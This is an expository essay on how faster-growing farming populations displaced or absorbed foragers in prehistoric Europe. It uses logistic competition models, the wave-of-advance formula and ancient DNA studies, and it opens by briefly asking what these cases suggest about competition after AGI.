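# How expanding farmers and settlers displaced slower-growing societies, and what this suggests about competition after AGI

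## What displacement means and how population growth can cause it

Displacement is a people's loss of land, numbers or separate existence as another people expands. It can happen through death, flight or absorption. From roughly 8,500 years ago, farmers with roots in Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, spread across Europe, where hunter-gatherers lived. Farmers speaking Bantu languages spread across the southern half of Africa. In the nineteenth century, the Nuer, a cattle-herding people of what is now South Sudan, took a large part of the land of their neighbours the Dinka, while European settlers took most of the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Population growth does not always lead to displacement. The Amish of North America and the French Canadians multiplied very quickly for generations without conquering anyone.

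Some writers on the long-term future, including Assadi in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, look to the spread of farming for hints about the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people can. If communities then compete openly, with no cap on the size or share of any of them, faster-growing communities might again displace slower-growing ones.

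The inference from past to future has three premises. First, differences in growth decided who ended up with the land in past contests. Second, the winners grew faster because of their cultures (their values and institutions). Third, the conditions of those contests would hold again after AGI. If all three are true, the communities that put most into increasing their numbers, territory or resources should come to hold nearly everything. Each premise can fail on its own. For example, farmers may have won by some means other than growth, or they may have grown faster because their ancestors happened to live near wild wheat.

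### What a people can lose

A people loses share when it becomes a smaller fraction of the total population. Losing share alone is not displacement, since a people can fall from half of a population to a tenth while growing every year. A people loses land when others take over territory that it used, and it loses numbers when deaths and departures exceed births. It is absorbed when it joins another people through marriage, adoption or capture, and its descendants live on as members of the other society.

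These losses often happen together, but not always. An epidemic can kill half of a people while the survivors keep all their land. A government can force a people onto a reserve where their numbers later recover. In settler colonialism, newcomers come to stay and replace the existing society instead of mainly ruling or taxing it. Wolfe (2006), in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, argued that its drive to eliminate native societies has at times become genocide, but that the two are distinct because settlers also dissolve a native society and build their own on the land they have seized. If that is right, a count of deaths measures only part of what happened.

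### How small differences compound

Suppose that a group makes up 1% of a population and grows by 2% a year, while everyone else grows by 1%. The ratio of the group to everyone else starts at 1 to 99 and rises each year by a factor of 1.02/1.01, or just under 1%. It reaches one to one when (1.02/1.01)^t = 99, which takes about 466 years. After another 466 years, the group is 99% of the population.

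This displaces nobody, because the slower group also multiplies about a hundredfold during the first 466 years, and only its share of the population shrinks. The timing depends heavily on the gap in growth rates. If the fast group grew by only 1.1% a year, it would need about 4,600 years to reach half the population. The gap also has to last for about eighteen generations, which requires the fast group's children to keep up its growth and remain members of it.

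The calculation also assumes there is enough room for this growth. The total population grows about two hundredfold by the halfway point, so a country of one million would then have about two hundred million people. At some point land or food runs short, and after that the growth rate alone is not enough to predict the outcome.

### Two peoples on the same land

Ecologists describe growth under limited resources with the logistic equation, which Mitteldorf, in *Life History Evolution in the Context of K Selection*, sets out for several competing populations at once. For two groups of sizes N₁ and N₂ it is

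dNᵢ/dt = rᵢNᵢ(1 − (N₁ + N₂)/Kᵢ)

The left side is the yearly change in group i's population. The growth rate r is the group's yearly proportional increase when land and food are not limiting. The carrying capacity K is the largest population the land can support under that group's way of life. The bracket slows growth as the land fills. It is close to 1 on nearly empty land, falls to zero when the combined population reaches the group's K, and is negative above that, so the group shrinks. Each person counts equally toward the combined population, so a farmer takes up as much of a forager's room as another forager would.

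Suppose two groups each start with one member on the same land, where K is 100 for both and r is 0.02 for one and 0.01 for the other. Crowding slows both groups by the same proportion, so the faster group always grows at twice the proportional rate of the slower one, and its size is always the square of the slower group's. Growth stops when the two add up to 100, with about 90.5 in the faster group and 9.5 in the slower one. The slower group never shrinks, but it ends up with under a tenth of the land.

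If the slow-growing group is instead there first, and one fast-growing newcomer joins 99 residents, the total is already 100 and neither group can grow. The newcomer's group stays at one whether its r is 2% or 20%. Mallet observes in *The struggle for existence* that when capacities are equal, the equation leaves the two groups in a neutral balance, so whatever mixture first fills the land persists.

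The outcome changes if the groups differ in K. If the slower-growing group's K is 50 and the other's is still 100, the group with the lower K starts to shrink once the combined population passes 50, while the other keeps growing until it holds all 100 places. This would happen even if the group with the lower K grew faster. It might fill the land to 50 first, but at that density the other group would still be growing at half its maximum rate per person, which would push the total above 50 and make the first group shrink. Mitteldorf's general rule for this model is that the population with the highest K eventually takes over, whatever the values of r. Fast growth therefore helps a group claim empty land, but taking occupied land depends on being able to live more densely. The rule is less reliable for very small populations, where chance matters, and it can fail if the effect of crowding depends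 on which groups are competing.

Researchers who model the arrival of farming in Europe rely on this difference. The basic model in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) assumes that farmers and foragers grew at the same rate, 3% a year, but sets the farmers' K at 1.28 people per square kilometre, twenty times the foragers' 0.064. Foragers already at that density begin to decline as soon as farmers settle among them. The size of the gap is an assumption, but its direction is well supported. *The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis* compared known societies and found that farmers use less land per person than foragers in groups of the same size. Assadi also attributes the farmers' success to the extra food they got from each piece of land, which is an argument about K and does not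 require farmers to have had a higher r.

Mallet would object to such a clean split. He prefers an older form of the equation, in which yearly growth per head is r − αN, where α is the amount by which each additional person lowers everyone's growth rate. Growth stops when N reaches r/α, so K depends on r and α, and anything that raises r also raises K. If crowding harms both groups equally, with α at 0.0002, growth rates of 0.02 and 0.01 give capacities of 100 and 50, and the faster-growing group displaces the slower one even when the land is full. The gap in growth per head stays at one percentage point, so the shares shift about as fast as in the compounding example, but here the slower group dwindles to nothing.

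Mallet's evidence comes from other organisms. In a survey of 128 studies of aquatic species exposed to toxic substances, for instance, the equilibrium population fell almost in proportion to r. It is less clear whether people behave like this, because they can marry later or change how they farm as land fills up. The reason a people grew fast also matters. If fewer of its children died, it should keep its advantage on full land, provided those children would still survive in crowded conditions. But if it had large families because land was free, it may lose the advantage when the free land runs out.

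### What the equation leaves out

The equation has no term for force, disease, intermarriage or the adoption of a rival's methods, and any of these can change the result. When killing or an epidemic empties land that was full, r matters again. Foragers who take up farming raise their own K and may stop losing. Intermarriage moves people from one group to the other without any extra deaths. *A three-population wave-of-advance model for the European early Neolithic* accounts for the adoption of farming by adding a rate at which foragers convert and tracking the converts separately from farmers of Near Eastern descent. Competition can also be much weaker than the equation implies. The simulation in *Ancient mitochondrial diversity reveals population homogeneity in Neolithic Greece* gives farmers their edge through a higher K, but it reproduced the foragers' long survival in central Europe only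 when competition there was switched off.

In *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025) modelled how the two populations affected each other. Each year, the model removes foragers in proportion to the number of foragers times the number of farmers, and a fraction of those removed join the farmers. Farmers suffer a similar loss, and migrants add to their numbers. The researchers fitted the model to archaeological dates from eastern Iberia, Denmark and the Japanese island of Kyushu. The foragers took on average about 341 years to disappear in Iberia, 523 in Kyushu and 735 in Denmark, though in more than half of the fitted Danish runs some foragers remained at the end of the period.

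Kyushu suggests that population growth doesn't always decide the outcome. The farming population there seems to have grown more slowly than those in the two European regions, while the foragers' losses from contact were higher. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the foragers' decline drove the replacement, at least at first. The estimates have wide, overlapping ranges, so this evidence is suggestive at best. The model also combines killing, disease, ruined hunting grounds and people moving away into one contact term, so it can't separate the causes of loss. In their simulations, no single quantity determined the outcome, and farmers and foragers could coexist indefinitely where losses from contact were low on both sides.

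### How displacement shows in the evidence

Geneticists measure displacement as ancestry turnover, the share of a region's earlier ancestry that newcomers' ancestry replaces. To estimate it for Europe, LaPolice and colleagues chose 21 early farmers from the Balkans and the Aegean and 18 western hunter-gatherers to represent the two source populations. A program compared the frequencies of gene variants across the genome in each ancient individual, in the sources and in several more distant populations, and found the mixture of sources that fitted best. A person whose best fit was 80% farmer and 20% hunter-gatherer counted as having 80% farmer ancestry. The team dropped individuals whom no mixture fitted well, those whose estimates had wide margins of error, and those with more than a trace of ancestry from the later steppe migrations, which left 618 people.

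Ancestry shares alone don't show how farming spread or whether foragers were killed. Suppose that farmers fill a region at twenty times the foragers' density, and that every forager then marries into a farming village. Forager ancestry in the merged population would be 1 part in 21, or under 5%. The foragers' society would have been replaced, even though nobody died early. Low ancestry turnover also does not prove that farming spread mainly as an idea. In simulations by LaPolice and colleagues, the farming population's own growth and movement determined how fast farming spread, but a modest rate of conversion among foragers kept farmer ancestry from spreading far, because the converts' children carried farming onward. DNA also can't show whether a forager joined the farmers willingly.

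Archaeologists can study houses, tools, diet and sometimes wounds, which DNA does not reveal. But objects can spread without the people who made them. The Bell Beaker complex, a set of pottery and other goods from about 4,800 to 4,000 years ago, appeared in both Iberia and central Europe among people with little genetic connection to each other. When it later reached Britain, nearly the whole gene pool there was replaced.

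Archaeologists also estimate population size by counting radiocarbon dates, assuming that more people leave more datable remains. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, did this with 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado. The foragers there grew by about 0.04% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, doubling roughly every 1,700 years, and European populations that were farming or adopting farming grew at the same rate. This is weak evidence against the idea that farmers displaced foragers by growing faster, because it compares farmers and foragers on different continents who never met, and because an average over millennia is a poor guide to r, the rate at which a population grows when it has room to spare. Zahid and colleagues also found shorter periods of growth and decline at more than ten times the long-run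 rate, and replacement in any one region may take only a few centuries.

Other counts do show such bursts. *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C* reports steady growth across Europe and the Near East, with no lasting change when farming began, but also an unusual rise between about 7,800 and 7,300 years ago, while farming was spreading across Europe. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that the population of the central Mediterranean rose markedly when farming arrived around 8,100 years ago and peaked some 600 years later. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* found that growth on Kyushu shifted about a century after the first rice farming. The counts may even understate the farmers' gains. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* points out that the method normally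 gives every site equal weight, though forager camps probably held fewer people than farming villages.

Languages also provide evidence of past migrations. Related languages point to a common origin, and the way a language family branches can suggest the order in which its speakers spread. But a people can give up its language and stay where it is, as most of the Irish did.

Census records come closest to counting displacement directly, because they give numbers and places, and often ethnic group as well. But they usually begin only after the newcomers have taken control, and officials decide whom to count and how to classify them. Early United States censuses, for example, left out most Native people. A census can also make absorption look like death, because a woman who marries into another people may be counted, along with all her children, as a member of that people.

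## Anatolian farmers and the hunter-gatherers of Europe

The first farmers in Anatolia were local hunter-gatherers. At Boncuklu in central Anatolia, around 10,000 years ago, people grew crops on a small scale and still hunted and gathered. Farming reached most of Europe's foragers through farmers arriving from elsewhere. *Regional population collapse followed initial agriculture booms in mid-Holocene Europe* (Shennan, Downey et al., 2013) dates its arrival around the Aegean to about 8,500 years ago. Five centuries later there were farmers north of the Danube, in what are now Hungary and Romania.

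From there farming spread along two routes. Some farmers moved along the northern shore of the Mediterranean, reaching southern France by about 7,700 years ago and Iberia soon afterwards. Others moved inland across the plains of central Europe from about 7,500 years ago, settling on loess, a fertile wind-blown soil, and reached the Paris Basin in three or four centuries. Archaeologists call these inland farmers the Linear Pottery culture, or LBK after its German name. The advance then stopped for about a thousand years, and farming spread to Britain, Ireland and northern Europe only around 6,000 years ago.

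### People or ideas

Demic diffusion is the spread of a way of life through the movement and growth of the people who practise it, whereas in cultural diffusion other people adopt it. Only demic diffusion would make Europe a case of displacement by a growing population, because foragers who learned to farm would have kept their land and left descendants there.

Archaeologists could not settle the matter from objects alone. Early genetic work on maternal lineages pointed to a large contribution from the foragers. According to *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion of Neolithic farmers* (Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues, 2025), the debate turned decisively when Bramanti and colleagues compared ancient DNA from central Europe's hunter-gatherers and first farmers and found sharp differences. Later work traced the farmers to western Anatolia and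 the Aegean. But the foragers also left descendants. *The spatiotemporal patterns of major human admixture events during the European Holocene* estimates that the Anatolian share of ancestry in Neolithic groups across Europe ranged from about 40% to 98%.

Both processes took place, and researchers now dispute how much each contributed. To measure this, they need a model of how a farming population would spread if no hunter-gatherers took up farming.

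### The wave of advance

In the 1970s and 1980s, the archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza modeled the spread of farming across Europe. They combined logistic population growth, which slows as land fills up, with random movement. In their model, children settle some distance from their parents, and this moves the edge of the farmed area forward without anyone setting out to colonize Europe.

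The speed follows from what happens at that edge. Farmers are dense behind the front and thin ahead of it. Where they are thin, crowding hardly matters, so they multiply at the full growth rate r. Moves go in every direction, but because more farmers live behind the edge than ahead of it, more people move forward than back. Suppose that density falls off with distance x ahead of the front as e^(−sx), so that a larger s means a steeper edge. Movement then pushes the edge forward by Ds kilometres a year, where D measures how far people disperse, and growth pushes it forward by r/s. A steep edge gains a lot from movement and little from growth, and a gentle edge the reverse. The total, Ds + r/s, is smallest when the two parts are equal, which happens when s is √(r/D). Each part is then √(rD). A population that starts out in a limited area settles down to this minimum speed:

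v = 2√(rD)

The diffusion coefficient, D, is the average squared distance that people move in a generation, divided by 4T, where T is the generation length in years. Long moves count heavily because the distances are squared. The factor is 4 because people spread over a surface rather than along a line.

*The Neolithic spread in Europe* (Fort, 2025) collects values for the formula. For r it uses 0.026 a year, the growth rate of a small population on the Bass Strait islands, between Australia and Tasmania, in the nineteenth century. One source of distances is the Majangir, a farming people of Ethiopia. Grouped by distance from their birthplaces, 40% lived about 2.4 km away, 17% lived 14.5 km away, another 17% lived 36.2 km away and 26% lived 60.4 km away. The average of the squared distances is about 1,209 square kilometres. With a generation of 32 years, D is 1,209 / (4 × 32), or about 9.4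 square kilometres a year, and v is 2√(0.026 × 9.4), or 0.99 km a year.

The formula treats births and moves as continuous, but people tend to grow up in one place and then move. Fort's simulations therefore go by generations, and in each one the population first reproduces and then disperses. At 2.6% a year, the population multiplies about 2.3 times in a 32-year generation. With the same Majangir distances, this gives a front speed of 1.02 km a year, so this correction makes little difference here. The archaeological estimate that Fort uses, from radiocarbon dates at 735 sites in Europe and the Near East, is 0.9 to 1.3 km a year.

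The match is good, but it depends partly on the choice of the Majangir. The Issongos of the Central African Republic moved shorter distances, and with their figures the formula gives only 0.54 km a year. Counting by generations raises this to 0.76, because the one person in a hundred who moved 100 km then adds much more to the speed of the front. Strictly, the distances should be measured from a parent's birthplace to the child's, but most surveys recorded others, such as the distance between spouses' birthplaces. Fort checked whether this matters with a census of the Yanomamö of the Amazon, the only one he knows of that allows all the calculations, and found that the different distances gave similar speeds. He acknowledges that one group of Amazonian gardeners is a small sample.

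The formula omits K and the foragers' growth rate, which limits what it can show about whether faster growth wins land. The front's speed depends on how fast farmers multiplied where they had room, whether or not the foragers could have multiplied just as fast. *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion* points out that earlier studies took r from pre-industrial farmers who had settled empty land, not from measurements in prehistoric Europe. A front speed of 1 km a year therefore suggests that early farmers multiplied quickly at the frontier, but it is not evidence that they had a higher r than the people they met.

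### Why the speed cannot settle the dispute

Foragers who convert also add to the number of farmers at the front, which can speed it up. Fort found that the observed speed is consistent with between 0% and 40% of early farmers having had children with a forager or taught one to farm. That range covers both an almost pure migration and a spread in which conversion was common.

The formula shows why the range is so wide. Suppose births add 3% a year to the farmers at the edge and conversions add another 0.1%. Growth rises from 3% to 3.1%, and because speed depends on the square root of growth, the front moves less than 2% faster. No set of radiocarbon dates is precise enough to detect this. Even a conversion rate ten times higher would raise the speed by only about 15%, which is well within the uncertainty about how far people moved.

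The rate at which hunter-gatherers took up farming affected the farmers' ancestry far more than it affected the speed of their spread. Converts' children helped found the next settlements, so Anatolian ancestry was diluted again at each step across the continent. LaPolice and colleagues therefore fitted one model to both speed and ancestry.

They began with a simplified Europe, a strip 3,000 km long with farmers on the first 200 km and foragers on the rest. The equations track three groups: farmers of Anatolian descent (A), farmers of forager descent (B) and foragers (H). With N for all three together, they can be written as

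∂A/∂t = D ∂²A/∂x² + rA(1 − N/Kf)

∂B/∂t = D ∂²B/∂x² + rB(1 − N/Kf) + C

∂H/∂t = D ∂²H/∂x² + rH(1 − N/Kh) − C

The first term on each right-hand side is random movement and the second is logistic growth, with the farmers' capacity Kf twenty times the foragers' capacity Kh. C is the number of foragers who convert each year. It leaves the third equation and enters the second:

C = fH(A + B) / (A + B + γH)

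Here f is the learning rate, and γ sets how strongly foragers prefer to learn from other foragers. When farmers are still rare, C is roughly f/γ per farmer, so a pioneer farmer converts about f/γ foragers a year. The team found that this ratio almost entirely determined the final ancestry. Once it reached 0.1 per generation, or about 0.004 a year, less than half of the ancestry across the strip was Anatolian, which the DNA evidence rules out for Europe.

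Their second model simulated individual people. Each had an age, a position on a map, a way of life, and a chromosome with markers showing which segments came from farmers. Every year people moved a random distance, typically about 5 km in each direction, which the team chose because it made the farming front advance about 1 km a year. They looked for mates within 10 km. A forager converted to farming with a probability of f times the share of farmers nearby, and the child of a mixed couple became a farmer. The team took death rates by age from Neolithic skeletons and made them rise with crowding. Crowding accounted for nearly all of the displacement. A forager surrounded by farmers at full density faced about twenty times the normal risk of death, because the land held twenty times as many people as foraging could feed.

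The team ran the simulation with different learning rates and compared the results with their ancestry estimates for 618 Neolithic individuals. The farmers' share of ancestry in these individuals falls by about 7.6 percentage points for every 1,000 km from the origin of farming, which the team placed just east of Ankara. The best-fitting learning rate was 0.0008 a year on a plain square map and 0.0010 on a map of Europe. The estimate changed only slightly when the team added mountain barriers, allowed faster travel along the Danube and the Mediterranean, or used a different mortality curve. Fitting the early and late Neolithic individuals separately gave rates of 0.0007 and 0.0013. LaPolice and colleagues consider the early figure the most representative of the expansion, and conclude that less than 0.1% of farmers converted a forager in any year.

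They also asked how much intermarriage could explain the same pattern if nobody learned to farm from neighbours. To match it, about 98.4% of matings had to be within a group. When they lowered this to less than 90%, Anatolian ancestry dwindled to nothing at the far end of the map. Learning and intermarriage affect ancestry in the same way, so the DNA cannot show how much of each there was. Each estimate gives an upper limit on either learning or intermarriage, assuming there was none of the other.

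Other genetic evidence also suggests that mixing was rare. In *The ancient cline of haplogroup K*, Isern, Fort and de Rioja (2017) tracked a maternal lineage that was common among early farmers and almost absent among Europe's foragers. Among 513 Neolithic individuals, the lineage became rarer with distance from Syria, at a rate implying that only about 2% of farmers mixed with foragers or taught them to farm. Fort's later estimates, from maternal and paternal lineages, centre on 3.5% per generation, with a range of 1% to 8%. The rate found by LaPolice and colleagues comes to about 2.5% per generation, which is within that range.

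Fort uses the term "cultural effect" for the share of farming's speed of spread that came from foragers converting to it. Estimates based on speed alone ranged from zero to about 40%. Data on maternal lineages narrowed the range to between 0.7% and 2.3%, and LaPolice and colleagues estimated 0.5%. On this evidence, farming would have crossed Europe almost as fast if no foragers had taken it up.

The modelling rests on some strong assumptions. In the main version, farmers never go back to foraging, although a variant in which the children of mixed couples could take up either parent's way of life gave similar results. The twentyfold gap in capacity comes from older estimates, not from the DNA. And f counts every conversion alike, whatever the reason.

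### Growth without new ancestry

Farming can also spread through farmers' own population growth without carrying their ancestry far. In the simulations by LaPolice and colleagues, this happened at learning rates between about 0.5% and 10% a year, well above the rate that fits Europe.

Before farming reached Europe, it spread within southwest Asia with little ancestry turnover, which geneticists took as a sign that ideas had spread rather than people. The simulations suggest that a growing farming population could have driven that spread too, absorbing local people as it went. Europe's ancestry did change, but that result depended on a conversion rate of about 0.1% a year. At 1% a year, the farming population would have expanded at much the same speed, and most of Europe would have taken up farming while keeping its old ancestry.

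Foraging societies would have disappeared either way, but if foragers had joined farming villages at the higher rate, most people in those villages would have been descendants of foragers. Small differences in whom the farmers let in, or in who wanted to join, determined whose descendants inherited the land, which makes it hard to say what prevails in such a contest.

### Mixing that began late

Tsoupas and colleagues (2025) studied where the forager ancestry in later farmers came from along the inland route, if farmers and foragers hardly mixed as the front passed. They used high-quality DNA from 67 individuals, 51 farmers and 16 hunter-gatherers, from 17 sites between northwestern Anatolia and central Europe. They simulated the expansion on a map divided into cells of 100 by 100 km, where both populations could live in the same cell. They ran six scenarios, in which the rate of mixing stayed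 constant, rose with time, or changed with distance from Anatolia. They then compared the genetic diversity that each scenario produced with that of the real individuals.

In the most probable of the six scenarios, with a probability of 0.77, mixing rose over time in each place. Tsoupas and colleagues estimate that it started at zero when farmers arrived and later reached about 5%, with an upper limit of 10%. They estimate that the rise lasted about 1,750 years, but the range is 50 to 3,400, so this is little more than a guess. They could not tell whether mixing was more common in the northwest or the southeast. Their older farmer samples came mostly from near Anatolia and their younger ones from central Europe, which makes time and place hard to separate.

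Low rates of mixing can still add up. Tsoupas and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which a rate of 5% at every stage of the advance produced farmers with about 50% forager ancestry. Foragers, or their children, seem to have joined farming villages, while few people went the other way. LaPolice and colleagues note that foragers in Atlantic France and Scandinavia who lived at the same time as neighbouring farmers show no farmer ancestry. Farming communities continued to absorb foragers long after the front had passed.

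Tsoupas and colleagues also estimated that the effective population of farmers was about five times that of the foragers, with a likely range of three to seven. This suggests that the real gap in density may have been narrower than the twentyfold gap LaPolice and colleagues assumed. The two figures do not directly contradict each other, because effective population is the size of an idealized population with the same genetic diversity and is usually smaller than a head count.

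In the best-fitting simulations, about 2% of farmers' moves were long-distance, averaging roughly 800 km. Without such moves, only 0.03% of simulations had farmers everywhere the real farmers appeared, at the right dates. Inland farmers must sometimes have moved far ahead to good land and settled the areas in between later. This would also have left room between settlements for foragers to carry on.

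Competition between the two populations was weak, at an estimated 20% in the northern part of the route, meaning that they shared about a fifth of their resources. In the standard competition model, each farmer then reduces the number of foragers the land can support by a fifth of a person. Five farmers for every forager the land could otherwise support would be just enough to displace the foragers entirely. The estimates therefore put the foragers close to the line between slow disappearance and lasting coexistence, which fits the long period when both populations lived in central Europe. With slightly less competition or slightly fewer farmers, the foragers might have stayed, as some did for many centuries in the wetlands of the Rhine and Meuse.

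### Did farmers really grow faster?

None of these models shows that farmers had a higher growth rate than foragers. LaPolice and colleagues gave both groups the same growth rate (r), and farmers still took over Europe in the model. The main evidence for faster growth among farmers comes from cemeteries.

The French demographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel noticed that young people make up a larger share of the skeletons in early farming cemeteries than in those of foragers. This mostly reflects higher birth rates rather than worse health. A population with many births has many children relative to adults, so a larger share of those who die are young. He called the change the Neolithic demographic transition. In the data behind *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, the median share of young skeletons rises from 0.16 among foragers to 0.27 among farmers. The share climbed for about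 720 years after farming arrived and then stayed roughly level for nearly a thousand years.

Cemeteries do not show how many children survived, however. Page, Viguier and colleagues (2016), in *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion*, studied this among the Agta, foragers in the Philippines, some of whom have settled and begun to cultivate. Blood tests on 345 people showed more viral and worm infections in settled camps, and more of the children there died. But settled women had enough extra births to end up with more surviving children. This is a plausible explanation of how a population grew while its health got worse. It also bears on whether the winners' culture made them grow, because the Agta women who settled came from the same people as those who did not, but lived differently.

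Page, Ringen and colleagues (2024), in *Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters*, gathered data on 10,250 women in 27 small-scale societies. Societies that anthropologists label as farmers did not have more children than those they label as foragers. The typical forager woman had 4.6 children, against 5.6 for small-scale gardeners and 4.1 for more intensive farmers, though all three estimates have wide margins of error. But women who farmed more had more children, by about a third of a child for each standard deviation increase in farming. This link did not appear everywhere, and schooling and paid work, which lower fertility, complicate any comparison of living peoples. The study supports a modest effect of farming on births, but not a general rule that farming peoples outbreed foraging ones.

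Zahid and colleagues found that foragers and early farmers both grew by about 0.04% a year over the long run, which counts against the idea that farmers outgrew foragers. They also calculated that, with the death rates of modern hunter-gatherers, this growth takes 4.11 births per woman, and that only 4.15 births would double it. Some researchers think that farming added two births per woman. If nothing else had changed, the population would have grown by about 1.6% a year, enough to multiply it around a hundred thousand times in the 720 years of rising births. Deaths must have caught up with births fairly soon, as the sick children in settled Agta camps would suggest.

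Living forager populations often grow much faster than 0.04% a year. Gurven and Davison (2019), in *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history are necessary to explain the forager population paradox*, examined ten small-scale populations and found all of them growing, by 1.6% a year on average. Among the five hunter-gatherer peoples with the least outside influence, growth ranged from 0.2% for the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa to 2.6% for the Ache of Paraguay. A hundred people growing at 1% a year would become 7.5 billion in under two thousand years, so past foragers cannot have sustained that rate. Gurven and Davison think the most realistic explanation combines occasional disasters with somewhat higher mortality or lower fertility. Modern foragers may not be typical of ancient ones, but if ancient foragers could also grow at 1% or 2% in good times, any advantage farmers had in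 r was probably much smaller than their advantage in K.

Shennan and colleagues used 7,944 radiocarbon dates to estimate how population changed in twelve regions of western Europe. To avoid mistaking noise for growth, they compared each region with 50,000 artificial records generated on the assumption that population rose smoothly. In ten of the regions, population rose significantly above this trend after farming arrived. The booms lasted from 250 years in Ireland and southern Germany to about 1,020 in the Rhône valley and Languedoc. At some point, most regions lost people on a scale comparable to the 30% to 60% that historians estimate for the Black Death.

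Shennan and colleagues found no link between these falls and climate. They suggest that farmers may have outgrown or exhausted their land, or that disease may have struck, but they consider both explanations speculative. The falls are less well established than the booms. *Tracing long-term demographic changes*, which reconstructs population from settlements, finds no steep early drop in central Europe or southern Scandinavia, but *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* cites both settlement counts and radiocarbon dates as evidence of a decline within a few hundred years.

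A short burst of growth towards a higher population limit would account for most of this. According to *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability*, regional populations in this period seldom grew by more than 0.5% a year. At that rate a population grows fivefold in about 320 years and twentyfold in about 600, both within the range of the booms that Shennan and colleagues found. Then the land is full, deaths catch up with births, and growth falls to almost nothing. Nearby foragers could have had the same potential to grow, but they were already close to the much lower limit that foraging allowed.

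Averages over thousands of years then hide the burst. A fivefold rise spread over 7,000 years adds only about 0.02 percentage points to the yearly growth rate, and a bust that halves the population cancels almost half of that. A lasting twentyfold rise would be easier to detect, because it would add about 0.04 points, doubling the long-run rate. The radiocarbon record is therefore more consistent with a gap like the one Tsoupas and colleagues estimated than with the one LaPolice and colleagues assumed, unless the counts understate the farmers' gains.

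A growth rate of 0.5% is far below the 2.6% or 3% in the wave-of-advance models. With the Majangir distances, it gives a front speed of only 0.43 km a year, less than half of what archaeologists observe. Farmers at the frontier must have multiplied much faster than the regional averages suggest or moved further than the Majangir did, and probably both. The regional averages mix pioneers on open land with families in crowded older villages, and the simulations by Tsoupas and colleagues required occasional leaps of hundreds of kilometres.

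Farming populations probably grew faster than foraging ones for a few centuries in each region, and farmers perhaps had more births as well. But the best-supported reason for the faster growth is that a hectare of wheat feeds more people than a hectare of forest. This would have favoured the farmers even if they had wanted no more children than the foragers did.

### Violence

Tsoupas, speaking for the University of Geneva, said that the transition involved long coexistence and growing intermarriage rather than violent confrontation or complete replacement. The evidence for coexistence is good. In the Iron Gates, a gorge on the Danube, hunter-gatherers and early farmers lived side by side for centuries and barely mixed. Weak competition and late intermarriage are also hard to reconcile with a continent-wide campaign of extermination.

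They are still compatible with a good deal of local killing. The simulation has no separate term for violence, and with DNA from 67 people, it would be hard to distinguish a raid that drove foragers from a valley from other causes of their decline. Around 7,000 years ago the LBK culture went through a crisis that left massacre sites, mass graves and many abandoned settlements. These remains come from farming communities, and they do not establish that foragers were the attackers or the main victims. Tsoupas and colleagues suggest that the crisis may have helped foragers join the farming population, since it thinned out the villages just before forager ancestry began to rise.

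Farmers could also have coerced foragers without injuring them. LaPolice and colleagues suggest that competition for resources, social hierarchy and economic dependence might have pushed foragers into farming, and they take the signs of Neolithic conflict as a hint that some had no choice. We can't tell from the skeletons or the DNA how many foragers were killed by farmers, and how many moved away or raised fewer children as fields replaced the forest around them.

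## Foragers who held out in northern Europe, and farmers who were replaced in turn

Farmers of Anatolian descent did not take all of Europe. Around 7,500 years ago, LBK farmers settled the loess in the south of what are now the Netherlands and Belgium. Hunter-gatherers remained to the north, among the river channels, peat bogs and dunes of the Rhine, Meuse and Scheldt delta. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) analyses DNA from 112 people who lived in the delta and the surrounding river valleys between about 10,500 and 3,700 years ago. The spread of farming replaced 70% to 100% of local ancestry in most of Europe, but in this area a population with about half its ancestry from hunter-gatherers lasted until around 4,500 years ago, some three thousand years longer than in most other regions.

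### Farming without a takeover

Archaeologists divide the wetland communities into three successive cultures: Swifterbant (from about 7,000 years ago), Hazendonk (from about 6,000) and Vlaardingen (from about 5,500). Their people lived on patches of higher ground, such as river dunes and levees. The Swifterbant and Hazendonk communities farmed but got most of their food by hunting, fishing and gathering. More intensive farming began only about 5,000 years ago, when a simple plough arrived.

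The ten earliest individuals from this farming period, all from Swifterbant sites, differed widely in ancestry. A mother and her daughter had only hunter-gatherer ancestry, one person had 84%, three had 60% to 63%, and four had 37% to 45%. Over the next 1,500 years or so, the typical share of hunter-gatherer ancestry was 40% to 50%.

Much of the farmer ancestry came from women. Fathers pass the Y chromosome to their sons, and all 43 men in the comparison had Y chromosomes of types common among Europe's hunter-gatherers before farming. Mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, probably came from farmers in 50 of 71 people. Farmer ancestry was also more common on the X chromosome than in the rest of the genome, which suggests that it came mostly from women, because women have two X chromosomes and men have one.

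Even a small flow of this kind adds up over generations. Suppose that 5% of the mothers in each generation of a forager community come from farming villages, and that no farming men join. Mothers supply half of the children's genes, so the hunter-gatherer share of ancestry shrinks by 2.5% per generation and reaches one half after about 27 generations. Maternal lineages change twice as fast, so by then about three quarters of them come from farmers, while every male line is still local. The real figures are similar, with 70% of maternal lineages and 50% to 60% of total ancestry coming from farmers.

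In the delta, foragers absorbed farmers, whether through marriage or capture. The archaeologist Quentin Bourgeois, one of the study's lead authors, suggests in Universiteit Leiden's *DNA study reveals remarkable stability in prehistoric Low Countries populations* (2026) that these farmers probably brought crucial knowledge of farming. The communities they joined used that knowledge selectively and kept their own way of life.

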